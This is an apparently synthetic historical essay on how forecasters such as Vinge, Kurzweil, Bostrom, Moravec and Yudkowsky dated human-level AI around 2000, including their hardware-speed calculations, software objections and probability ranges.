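# Forecasts of human-level AI in the early 2000s and the case for hedging against a late arrival

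## What was being forecast, and by whom

Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a person can do. By about 2000, nobody had built one or had a design that other researchers agreed would work. Between about 1998 and 2008, a loose group of inventors, roboticists, science-fiction writers, philosophers and programmers predicted when it would arrive and argued over the dates in essays, in books and on internet mailing lists. Their predictions ranged from 2006 to never. In this field, a timeline is one person's estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. It is most useful as a probability distribution over years, but many people named a single year.

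### The events that people dated

Some forecasters were predicting something beyond human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but do worse than a single brain in many fields. Bostrom's example is that you cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

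Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, partly because AIs would help build better AIs. The core of this argument came from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Even if the software did not improve, processors that doubled in speed every eighteen months would soon make the same mind think several times faster. Engineers could also copy a skill from one machine to another without training the second.

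A seed AI is an AI built to repeatedly improve its own design. Its makers need not bring it to human level themselves, because it is meant to do much of that work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, coined the term, according to LessWrong's *Seed AI*. In the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his default scenario was a single seed AI becoming superintelligent about as fast as physics allows. He contrasted a slow takeoff, lasting months or years, with a hard takeoff, lasting weeks or hours. He thought a very rapid takeoff was both the most likely outcome and the prudent one to design for.

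The Singularity is the loosest of these terms. It broadly means the period of very fast change expected to follow the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, but authors defined it differently. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made the word popular. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines it as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the world stop working. Vinge listed four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. His forecast is therefore not strictly one of human-level AI. He also thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence with networks and interfaces would be easier than building a mind from scratch.

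Other definitions of the Singularity were further from human-level AI. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues offered two. The first was the moment when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits begin to slow it. The second, which they credited to Vinge, was the horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. They expected this horizon to recede as people moved towards it, so it is hard to see how it could have a date. They nonetheless reported that the most common guess for the Singularity's "near edge" was about 2035.

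Annoyed by the confusion, Yudkowsky wrote a short essay in 2007 that distinguished three schools. It is now credited to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The first school holds that technology follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise dates. The second, Vinge's, holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter minds appear. The third, Good's, holds that an intelligence explosion would take progress off the old curve altogether. Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these claims support one another, while the strong versions tend to conflict. For instance, anyone who extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI implicitly rejects the strong forms of the other two views.

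### Why Kurzweil had two dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on optical character recognition and speech recognition, belonged to the first school. In the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online event, he expected a machine to be able to pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil used it as his marker for human-level AI, but he put the Singularity in the mid-2040s. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how the two dates fitted together. Kurzweil replied that one machine passing the test would not transform history immediately, because the transformation also required many more such machines, their growth into true superintelligences, and advanced nanotechnology, all of which would take time.

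His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the later date at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. AI Impacts questioned this threshold in a later review, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). It pointed out that, on Kurzweil's own figures, the world would be adding computing power equal to all living human brains every year by the early 2030s, and it could not see why this would not disrupt society if the events of the mid-2040s would. Kurzweil has kept both dates since, repeating them in 2017 (Galeon and Reedy, *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, 2017) and again in a Science Friday interview about his later book.

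Vinge and Kurzweil nearly agreed on when machines would surpass human intelligence, though they gave different dates for the Singularity. Vinge was dating the first greater-than-human intelligence, and said that he would be surprised if it came after 2030. Kurzweil put his Singularity at 2045, but he expected machines to reach human level in 2029 and to soar past people once they did.

Using a date for human-level AI to predict the date of the Singularity requires a theory of how fast change happens in between. Kurzweil's theory put about sixteen years between them, from 2029 to 2045. In Yudkowsky's default scenario the gap might be weeks, so someone who accepted both 2029 for human-level AI and Yudkowsky's account of seed AI would have had no reason to expect the Singularity as late as 2045.

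### The state of the field

AI programs at the time were strong in narrow areas but had no general ability. *Technological Singularity* (1993), the magazine version of Vinge's essay, said that chess programs could already beat almost all human players. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Banks used learning programs to catch credit-card fraud, and engineers were slowly improving speech and face recognition. In 2005 Stanley, a driverless Volkswagen from Stanford, completed a desert race staged by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

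AI researchers had also learned to be careful about promises. They had disappointed their backers so badly that by the late 1980s, as Dr. Dobb's Journal recalled in *AI* (2006), calling a product "artificial intelligence" was a sure way to kill it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the discipline and of MIT's AI laboratory, told an audience at Boston University in 2003 that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s." He complained that researchers had given up on building a fully autonomous thinking machine. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement in a field such as medicine, could not learn what most three-year-olds know, and their builders had to start again for each new problem. A subscriber using the name Spudboy100 (2003) forwarded Wired's report of the speech to the Extropians mailing list as *MINSKY Grumbles*.

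Wired had also asked other researchers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of an AI textbook, found the remark "surprising and disappointing" and pointed to tremendous progress in learning, vision, robotics and reasoning. He and Minsky were judging the field by different standards, and both could be right. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, also defended the recent work, but thought it was an open question how to get from there to an integrated, autonomous agent. The standards also tended to change over time. According to *Minsky slams modern AI* (Mind Hacks, 2005), people in the 1960s thought chess was beyond any computer because it required intelligence, then changed their minds about chess once computers began to win.

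Much of the field was no longer aiming at human-level AI. In a 2006 article for Skeptic, the computer scientist Peter Kassan described three camps (neural networks, symbolic computation and robotics) that had largely diverged, and much of their work had little to do with the original goal. Kassan was hostile to the field, but Minsky was making a similar complaint from within it.

### The people and their meeting places

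Academic researchers knew the technical problems best and had the most reason to be wary of naming a year. Bostrom noticed that there was new excitement among them in the late 1990s, but that many of the older researchers did not want to underestimate the difficulties again.

The popular futurists were more willing to give dates. Besides Vinge and Kurzweil, they included Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Many of the forecasts relied on his estimates of the brain's computing power.

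Their most attentive readers were on the mailing lists. The Extropians took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1988. Their interests included life extension, space development and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival. They were mostly libertarian and counted optimism among their principles. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was a newer list that focused more narrowly on superintelligence and its risks. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

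Yudkowsky wrote for both lists. He was born in 1979 and, according to a later interview in Scientific American, never attended college. He was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its formal mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", with "Friendly" meaning that it would benefit people and not harm them. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its founders at first worked towards an early arrival. In its own history, MIRI says that the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI might not share human values.

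Bostrom, then in his twenties, was starting an academic career that took him to Oxford. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shared many of the Extropians' interests but often disagreed with Yudkowsky, and the two later argued about the speed of an AI takeoff in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hal Finney was a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP. Eugen Leitl, who wrote from Germany, contributed regularly to the Extropians list.

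These people read and corrected one another's work. Bostrom thanked Finney and Hanson for comments on his 1998 paper, and in a 2002 chat Yudkowsky questioned Kurzweil and Vinge quoted Yudkowsky. When several of them named similar years, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among people working independently, because they used the same arguments and often the same numbers.

### Vinge's range

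Much of that shared material came from Vinge's essay, which he wrote for a March 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence "during the next thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be postponed indefinitely. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

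Vinge based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants had accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from hardware parity, the point at which they perform as many operations per second as the human brain is estimated to perform. Vinge did not think parity would be enough. He expected developing the software to involve false starts and much experiment, so a self-aware machine would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

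Vinge also took seriously the possibility that it would never happen. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If it never happened, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that never became intelligent.

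The later debate inherited all of this, including its vagueness. Vinge's "surprised" could mean that he was 70 per cent sure of his range or 95 per cent sure, which would call for very different plans. The range is also twenty-five years wide, which is most of a working life.

Some people were already planning around a forecast date. In January 2001, replying to an Extropians thread called "What's in store for 2008?", Yudkowsky wrote that he had stopped wondering how absurd it was to expect a Social Security cheque and had begun asking which things he needed to do before the Singularity. Taken far enough, that habit leads to an early-date plan, in which efforts are useful only if AI arrives by a given early date. The alternative is to hedge by setting aside some effort or money in case the main forecast is wrong. How much to set aside depends partly on diminishing returns, meaning that each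 further unit of effort on one thing achieves less than the unit before. A student choosing a subject in 2001, or a donor with a fixed sum to give, had to decide without knowing the date, and had little better guidance than Vinge's range.

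## Dates calculated from computer speed, and the software objection

Vinge gave his range without showing the arithmetic, but several other forecasters showed theirs, and most used the same method. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then projected computer speed forward from an existing machine at the historical doubling rate to find the year hardware would reach that speed. Finally, they added some years for AI researchers to get access to such a machine and for someone to write the software.

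These inputs varied in quality. Anyone could look up a computer's speed, and engineers had decades of records of how quickly speeds doubled. The brain's speed was an educated guess. Forecasters had almost no evidence about how long it would take to write the software, and critics concentrated on that gap.

### Bostrom's sum

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) briefly compared the speeds of computers and the brain in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A high-end PC then ran at about 1,000 MIPS and the fastest supercomputer at about 10 million. Typical estimates for the brain ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS. IBM was working on a supercomputer called Blue Gene, due around 2005, that would exceed 1 billion MIPS.

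Blue Gene would therefore be ten times as fast as the lower estimate for the brain and one hundredth as fast as the upper estimate. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, or about thirteen years at two years per doubling. Counting from 2005, that gives 2018, so Bostrom concluded that the best supercomputer would reach even the upper estimate before 2019. He considered two years a conservative doubling time. At eighteen months, the same calculation gives 2015.

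The steady doubling is known as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. Strictly, it describes how many transistors fit on a chip, but speed had risen along with density, so forecasters used it for both. Bostrom warned that it was only an observed pattern and could stop at any time. He still relied on it because it had held as computers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, and because chip makers planned their products around it.

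The calculation gives a date for the fastest machine in the world, so he allowed a few more years before AI researchers could experiment on comparable machines. He did not estimate when the software would be ready. He concluded that the hardware would almost certainly exist well before 2050, and that human-level AI within fifty years was a possibility to take seriously.

Bostrom had been more specific in his 1998 paper. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 trillion operations per second, and used the same range for the brain, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. With speeds doubling every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for access. For the software he offered "a wild guess" of about fifteen years, which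 meant 2012. His later dates depended on extending Moore's law past about 2012, when he thought it lost most of its predictive power.

In a postscript of March 2008, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50 per cent chance, all things considered. Readers could easily mistake those dates for his forecast, but he explained that he had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033 and that one could also set out a case against it.

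### How fast is a brain?

The lower figure of 10¹⁴ came from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which compared the retina with robot vision programs. The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does some processing before it sends signals to the brain. Moravec estimated that it detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

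The last step is the weak one, because Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume. By his own figures, the brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion against 100 million). Scaling by neurons would have given a brain of 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate.

Moravec cross-checked his answer against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each, so at chess alone the machine equalled an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took Kasparov's even match with Deep Blue as support for the figure. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. A tenth or a hundredth would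 have sounded just as plausible, so the check does not narrow the estimate much.

Bostrom reached the upper figure, 10¹⁷, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounding the result. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, assumed 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶.

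The gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ is a factor of a thousand, which is ten doublings, or ten to twenty years depending on the doubling time. Forecasters could therefore work with a fairly rough estimate of the brain's computing power, because an error of a factor of ten moved the date by only a few years.

A less obvious problem is that the brain estimate and the software problem are not independent. Moravec said that his figure was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. That much computing power would not be enough to simulate the neurons one by one. Someone must know what the groups do before writing such programs. Bostrom acknowledged that if nobody could work out these short cuts without first building a whole artificial brain, they would arrive too late to help build the first one. So a forecaster who uses the low figure to get an early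 date for hardware is also assuming a good deal of progress on software.

### Price instead of speed

A single sufficiently fast computer might not matter much. Moravec saw little reason to tie up a $20 million machine imitating one human when millions of real humans were available cheaply. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

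In the early 2001 thread about 2008 on the Extropians list, one poster extended this argument, claiming that with enough money people could have built a network of brain-like speed in the 1950s. The poster argued that the date that matters is when a computer can do a unit of processing more cheaply than a human engineer. From then on, "given the right software", companies could replace engineers with machines at no extra cost, and the machines could speed up the design of their successors.

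Dani Eder put numbers on this idea on SL4 in January 2003, in a thread called "Dating TEOTWAWKI" (the end of the world as we know it). Michael LaTorra quoted them in his reply. Eder estimated that a computer doing the work of one design engineer around the clock would be worth about $3 million. Estimates of the brain's speed ran from 100 to 100,000 teraflops (trillions of arithmetical operations per second). Dividing the value by the speed gives a break-even price of $30,000 per teraflop for the lowest estimate and $30 for the highest. Eder thought prices would fall that far in five to twenty years, between 2008 and 2023. Adding seven years for companies to put the machines to use gave a Singularity between 2015 and 2030.

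That range spans fifteen years entirely because of the uncertainty about the brain. Eder used single figures for the value of the machine and for the seven years, although neither was better established than the brain estimate. LaTorra liked the reasoning but thought the inputs were too uncertain to help much in fixing a date. He questioned the seven years in particular, because companies might adopt the new machines much faster than they had adopted PCs. If adoption took two years, Eder's range would start in 2010.

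The table sets these calculations side by side, together with the dates that Kurzweil gave in 2001.

| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine that must match it | Date for hardware | Allowance after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 (low), 2015–2024 (high) | Up to 10 years for access; software around 2012 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | None given |
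| Bostrom, 2000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | Before 2019 (high) | A few years for access; software undated |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2020 | About 10 years for software |
| Eder, 2003 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | $3 million computer | 2008–2023 | 7 years to deploy |

The dates differ less than the assumptions behind them. If one instruction counts as one arithmetical operation, Moravec's forecast required a price of about $10 per teraflop in Eder's units, and Kurzweil's required about five cents. Kurzweil could still give a date as early as 2020 because he believed that computing power was doubling every year.

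*Staring into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 as a teenager, differed from all of these calculations because the machines themselves changed the trend. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives its forecast date for human-level AI as 2021. Yudkowsky supposed that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once human-level AIs do the research, their speed doubles after two years. They then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the following two take six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so in this calculation computing speed becomes infinite within four years. Bostrom kept the doubling time fixed, and in his calculation the machines took fourteen years to become a hundred times faster.

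The calculation assumes that only thinking time delays a new chip, with no waiting for factories or experiments. It also allows no time for developing software. Yudkowsky assumed that machines would equal us once they matched the brain's raw processing power, so a computer that reached that speed would already be an AI researcher. He later rejected this way of forecasting. In December 2021, at the end of the year his calculation had pointed to, he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (Yudkowsky 2021).

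### Does software follow hardware?

The extra time forecasters allowed for software ranged from none in Yudkowsky's calculation to twenty years in a 1988 estimate by Waltz, who expected the hardware in 2017. AI Impacts also lists Waltz's estimate. Most of these allowances were round numbers. The best evidence that the delay would be short came from Moravec, who argued that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers.

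His main example was robot vision. At 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line. At 10 MIPS it could track complicated grey patches, as cruise missiles did, and at 100 it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Faster machines also changed how people wrote programs. Early programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. On this account, faster hardware reduces the amount of code people have to write by hand, because it lets programs learn.

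Moravec also attributed AI's decades of failure to the slow computers its researchers used. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers' computers stayed at about 1 MIPS because their funding shrank and they bought cheaper and cheaper machines. By his conversion, 1 MIPS is barely the brainpower of an insect. From 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. In 1996 the program EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer.

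This is a reasonable explanation of why AI had disappointed people, and Bostrom adopted it, but it is a weaker guide to the future. Moravec's examples from vision stop at 10,000 MIPS, where he admitted the data ran out, and his estimate for the brain is 10,000 times higher. Vision researchers also already knew roughly what they wanted their programs to compute, while nobody knew this for common sense.

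#### Lanier and Kurzweil

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought this assumption was wrong. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that hardware would keep improving, and that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But before computers could design their own successors, people would have to write the software to start the process, and he saw no evidence that they could.

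Lanier gave the example of a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took about an hour. Ten years later, on a far better laptop, he had to leave it running overnight. One reason is that for many tasks the work grows faster than the amount of data. If it grows with the square of the data, doubling the data quadruples the work, and a computer that is twice as fast will still take twice as long. Another reason is that the parts of a computer improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's disk had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it, so the connection became a bottleneck.

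Lanier's deeper complaint was that software is brittle. A small error can break a program completely, whereas a living thing would usually cope. Large programs also accumulate old code that nobody dares to change. Faster processors made this worse, since companies rushed out new versions to exploit them and programmers had no time to plan ahead. Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved, but he did not think Moore's law was fast enough to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He did not expect those achievements to arrive on a schedule, and in a postscript on Kurzweil that November, he maintained that fundamental intellectual progress was not inexorably speeding up.

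Some of Lanier's opponents accepted part of his argument. On the Extropians list, J. R. Molloy agreed that software had failed to keep up with hardware, though he thought Lanier had ignored what robotics laboratories were doing.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that fast hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and that he had never claimed otherwise. He argued that software had improved too, and that programs still felt slow because users kept asking them to do more. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser that knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with one year for hardware. He therefore expected the hardware by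 2020 and the software about ten years later.

The speech example is weak evidence of progress in software, because the newer program also ran on a far faster computer and nobody can tell from the price how much of the gain came from better software. The six-year doubling is more useful, since it is one of the few figures anyone gave for software. At that rate, programmers would become nearly thirty times as productive between 2001 and 2030, while hardware that doubles every year would improve about 500 million times. Whether a thirtyfold gain is enough depends on how much work there was to do. Kurzweil's productivity figure doesn't measure that, so he needed another argument, which he based on the brain.

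#### McCarthy

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he did not think the date depended much on the speed of computers. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people knew how to program them. He thought most AI researchers believed that the field needed new fundamental ideas, and he concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

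McCarthy had put it more bluntly in his slides for a talk in March 2004, where he wrote that human-level AI would take "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also wrote that there was no Moore's law for AI, and that neither the next thousandfold increase in speed, nor more facts in the hand-built database Cyc, nor bigger neural nets would be enough (McCarthy 2004).

Moravec thought Deep Blue had won at chess because its computing power was getting close to a brain's. McCarthy argued instead that if a program needs huge amounts of computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how the person does it. He offered the board game Go as a better test. Good players divide a Go position into smaller ones, analyse them separately and then consider how they interact. Chess programs had managed without this skill by examining millions of positions, but that did not work in Go, and Go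 programs were still very bad.

His view of ideas is hard to dispute, since anyone who could say when an idea would arrive would probably be close to having it. But it does not favour late dates over early ones. If each tenfold part of his range (5 to 50 years and 50 to 500) were equally likely, the median would be fifty years, the period that Bostrom asked people to take seriously. A forecast based on theory could be nearly as wide. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, also on AI Impacts' list, estimated that a general theory of intelligence would take one to fifty years, and that a machine that could solve problems about as well as a person in some technical professions would take another ten to fifteen.

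### Copying the brain

The usual answer to Lanier and McCarthy was that a solution already existed in nature. Bostrom argued that because human intelligence exists, software for it must be possible, and he described two ways engineers could copy nature's software if they could not invent their own.

One approach was to learn the brain's basic principles and build a machine that used them. The machine would resemble a toddler, able to learn but still in need of an education. The difficulty of this approach depends on how much of the brain's structure is innate, and in 1998 Bostrom had collected evidence that not very much of it is. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, it came to respond to visual features. In people who went blind early in life, the region that normally handles vision can help them read Braille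 by touch. If one region of cortex can take over another's function, the brain may rely on a few general learning rules, perhaps only two or three, and engineers would need to discover only those.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, argued that the brain's design should be within reach of engineers because the genome specifies it with so little information. The genome contains about 800 million bytes, but much of that is repetition, and he estimated that it would compress to 23 million bytes, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. He considered it conservative to expect detailed models of every brain region within thirty years. He pointed to software by Lloyd Watts that already reproduced more than a dozen of the regions involved in hearing and, as the front end of a speech recogniser, could pick out one speaker against background noise.

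The genome argument limits how complicated the brain's innate design can be, but it doesn't show how long people will take to discover that design. Programmers wrote Microsoft Word knowing what each part was for, whereas neuroscientists have to work backwards from the finished brain. Watts's models are better evidence because they worked. But they model hearing, which, like vision, is one of the brain's tasks that people can describe in advance.

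Bostrom's other way was to copy one particular brain without understanding it. Researchers such as Ralph Merkle had suggested that tiny machines could take a frozen brain apart and record every neuron and connection, and a computer could then simulate the whole network. This is the most direct reply to McCarthy because it needs no new idea about how thinking works, though it does require scanning technology that did not exist and much more computing power.

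In 2005, IBM and the Swiss university EPFL launched the Blue Brain project to simulate a small column of cortex with 10,000 neurons, which made it clearer how much more computing power a detailed brain simulation would need. Bostrom calculated in a postscript that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. That was about 77,000 times faster than the best supercomputer of the day, a gap of about sixteen doublings. If speed doubled every eighteen months, computers would get there around 2030; if it doubled every two years, they would get there in the late 2030s. A forecaster could therefore avoid the software problem by assuming a detailed brain simulation, but would have to accept a much later date for the hardware.

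The idea of copying the brain is a good argument that human-level AI is possible, but it helps much less in predicting when it will arrive. Lanier and McCarthy were mainly arguing about whether faster computers would lead to the necessary software, and evolution's success does not bear on that question. Vinge himself later took seriously the possibility that nobody would ever solve the software problem.

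### What happened to speed and price

The speeds of the fastest supercomputers stayed close to the forecasts. In October 2005 Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That exceeded Moravec's estimate for the brain, and the date fell within Bostrom's own window of 2004 to 2008. In 2000, however, he had expected Blue Gene to be about four times as fast. He had forecast that computers would reach the upper figure of 10¹⁷ "before 2019", and they did in June 2018, when Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran at about 1.2 × 10¹⁷.

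Prices are harder to compare, because a graphics card is not a whole computer and manufacturers quote peak speeds that few programs reach. Allowing for that, Eder's forecast also did well. In 2008 a $199 graphics card offered about one teraflop, far below the $30,000 threshold. In September 2020 Nvidia began selling its RTX 3080 for $699 with a peak of nearly 30 teraflops. That is about $23 per teraflop, below the $30 threshold and within Eder's five to twenty years. At that price $1,000 bought a little under half the computing speed Moravec estimated for the brain, so his forecast of the "2020s" was also reasonable. Kurzweil was much too optimistic. His forecast required 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 by 2020, and on this measure buyers got nearly 500 times less.

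People who extended the trend in computer speed for fifteen or twenty years were mostly right, at least when they assumed a doubling time of eighteen months or more. The record is much weaker evidence about the brain estimates, because neither the absence of AI nor a computer as fast as a brain but without the right program shows whether 10¹⁴ was the right figure. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate in 2005, Bostrom noted that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he still reported none. Perhaps the estimate was too low, or the software was late, or AI researchers could not afford such a machine. The forecasters had allowed for all of these possibilities, so it is hard to say what would have counted against their forecasts.

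Neither side was quite right about software. McCarthy's "No" to faster computers and bigger neural nets now looks wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined large neural networks with search and a lot of computing power, beat one of the world's best players at Go, the game he had chosen as a test. The strongest general-purpose programs of 2026, whether or not they count as human-level AI, are also enormous neural networks. Their designers needed new ideas, as he expected, but those ideas depended on hardware far more powerful than the 1970s computers he had thought fast enough. Kurzweil and Bostrom were right that machines would acquire most of their knowledge by learning, but engineers built these systems without mapping the brain region by region or scanning a frozen one.

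## The dates people gave, and how sure they were

A forecaster who names one year leaves out most of what a planner needs. Suppose that in 2001 someone gave human-level AI a 30 per cent chance of arriving in the 2010s, 25 per cent in the 2020s, 15 per cent in the 2030s, 10 per cent in the 2040s, and 20 per cent for anything later, including never. Asked for a date, this person could honestly say the 2010s, which is the most likely decade, or about 2028, which is the median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches one half. The forecast has no average date, because it includes the possibility that human-level AI never arrives.

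The peak comes before the median here, as it usually does in forecasts of AI. Human-level AI cannot arrive earlier than today, but it can be delayed by decades or centuries, so the curve tends to have a longer tail on the late side. On these numbers, a plan that needs AI before 2020 has a 30 per cent chance of working, even though the 2010s are the most likely decade.

Hardly anyone on the mailing lists gave a full probability distribution over arrival dates. Yudkowsky came closest, and he restated his figures often enough to trace how they changed.

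### Yudkowsky's moving date

In January 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that his date for the Singularity had "moved from 2025 to 2008", in a list of opinions he had changed. Jim Fehlinger (2001) quoted the line in *What's in store for 2008?* and recalled that the date had once been 2035, when Fehlinger would be 83. He was delighted by 2008 but did not believe it. He expected that year's desktop computers to run at about 10 gigahertz, and he thought all the world's computers combined would still be too crude to compare with a brain. He put his hopes in a new kind of hardware, such as molecular or quantum computing.

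Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late, mainly because he thought he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power for the job. He also now reasoned that because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, the brain needs enormous numbers of them working in parallel to do things that a fast processor could do one after another. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

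Yudkowsky mentioned the next day that the old date had come from an estimate that computers would reach 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2025. A cut of that size removes 10 to 13 doublings, or 15 to 20 years at eighteen months each, which moves 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. The argument about neurons was enough by itself to produce 2008, and nobody had checked it. When another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, asked for a write-up and some evidence, Yudkowsky answered that he was not making a career out of the argument and that his responsibility was to pick the best one he had and make his best guess from it. He had not written down his design for the AI either. The institute still had to get tax-exempt status, finish the design, raise money and hire engineers.

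Yudkowsky had moved his forecast by seventeen years because of one unpublished argument. His new range should therefore have been wide, but it excluded even his previous date.

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer that October, when he described his estimate as a curve peaking at 2008 to 2010 and falling to "below 5% at 2005 and 2020". The 2020 figure could be the chance of a Singularity in that single year, in which case a good deal of probability might lie beyond 2020. For example, a curve that stood at 4 per cent a year in 2020 and sank steadily to zero by 2030 would leave about 20 per cent for the 2020s. The figure could also be the total chance remaining after 2020. The next day Yudkowsky wrote that 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum", which fits the second reading, with about 5 per cent at each end.

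That forecast was very confident, leaving about one chance in twenty for everything after 2020, including the possibility that nobody ever succeeded. He assumed that there would be no nuclear war and no "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He also assumed an organised drive for the Singularity, and would have extended the range to 2025 without one. But he made no exception for ordinary regulation or a shortage of investment. He said that, barring a catastrophe, a Singularity in 2050 was "absurd" and not worth planning for.

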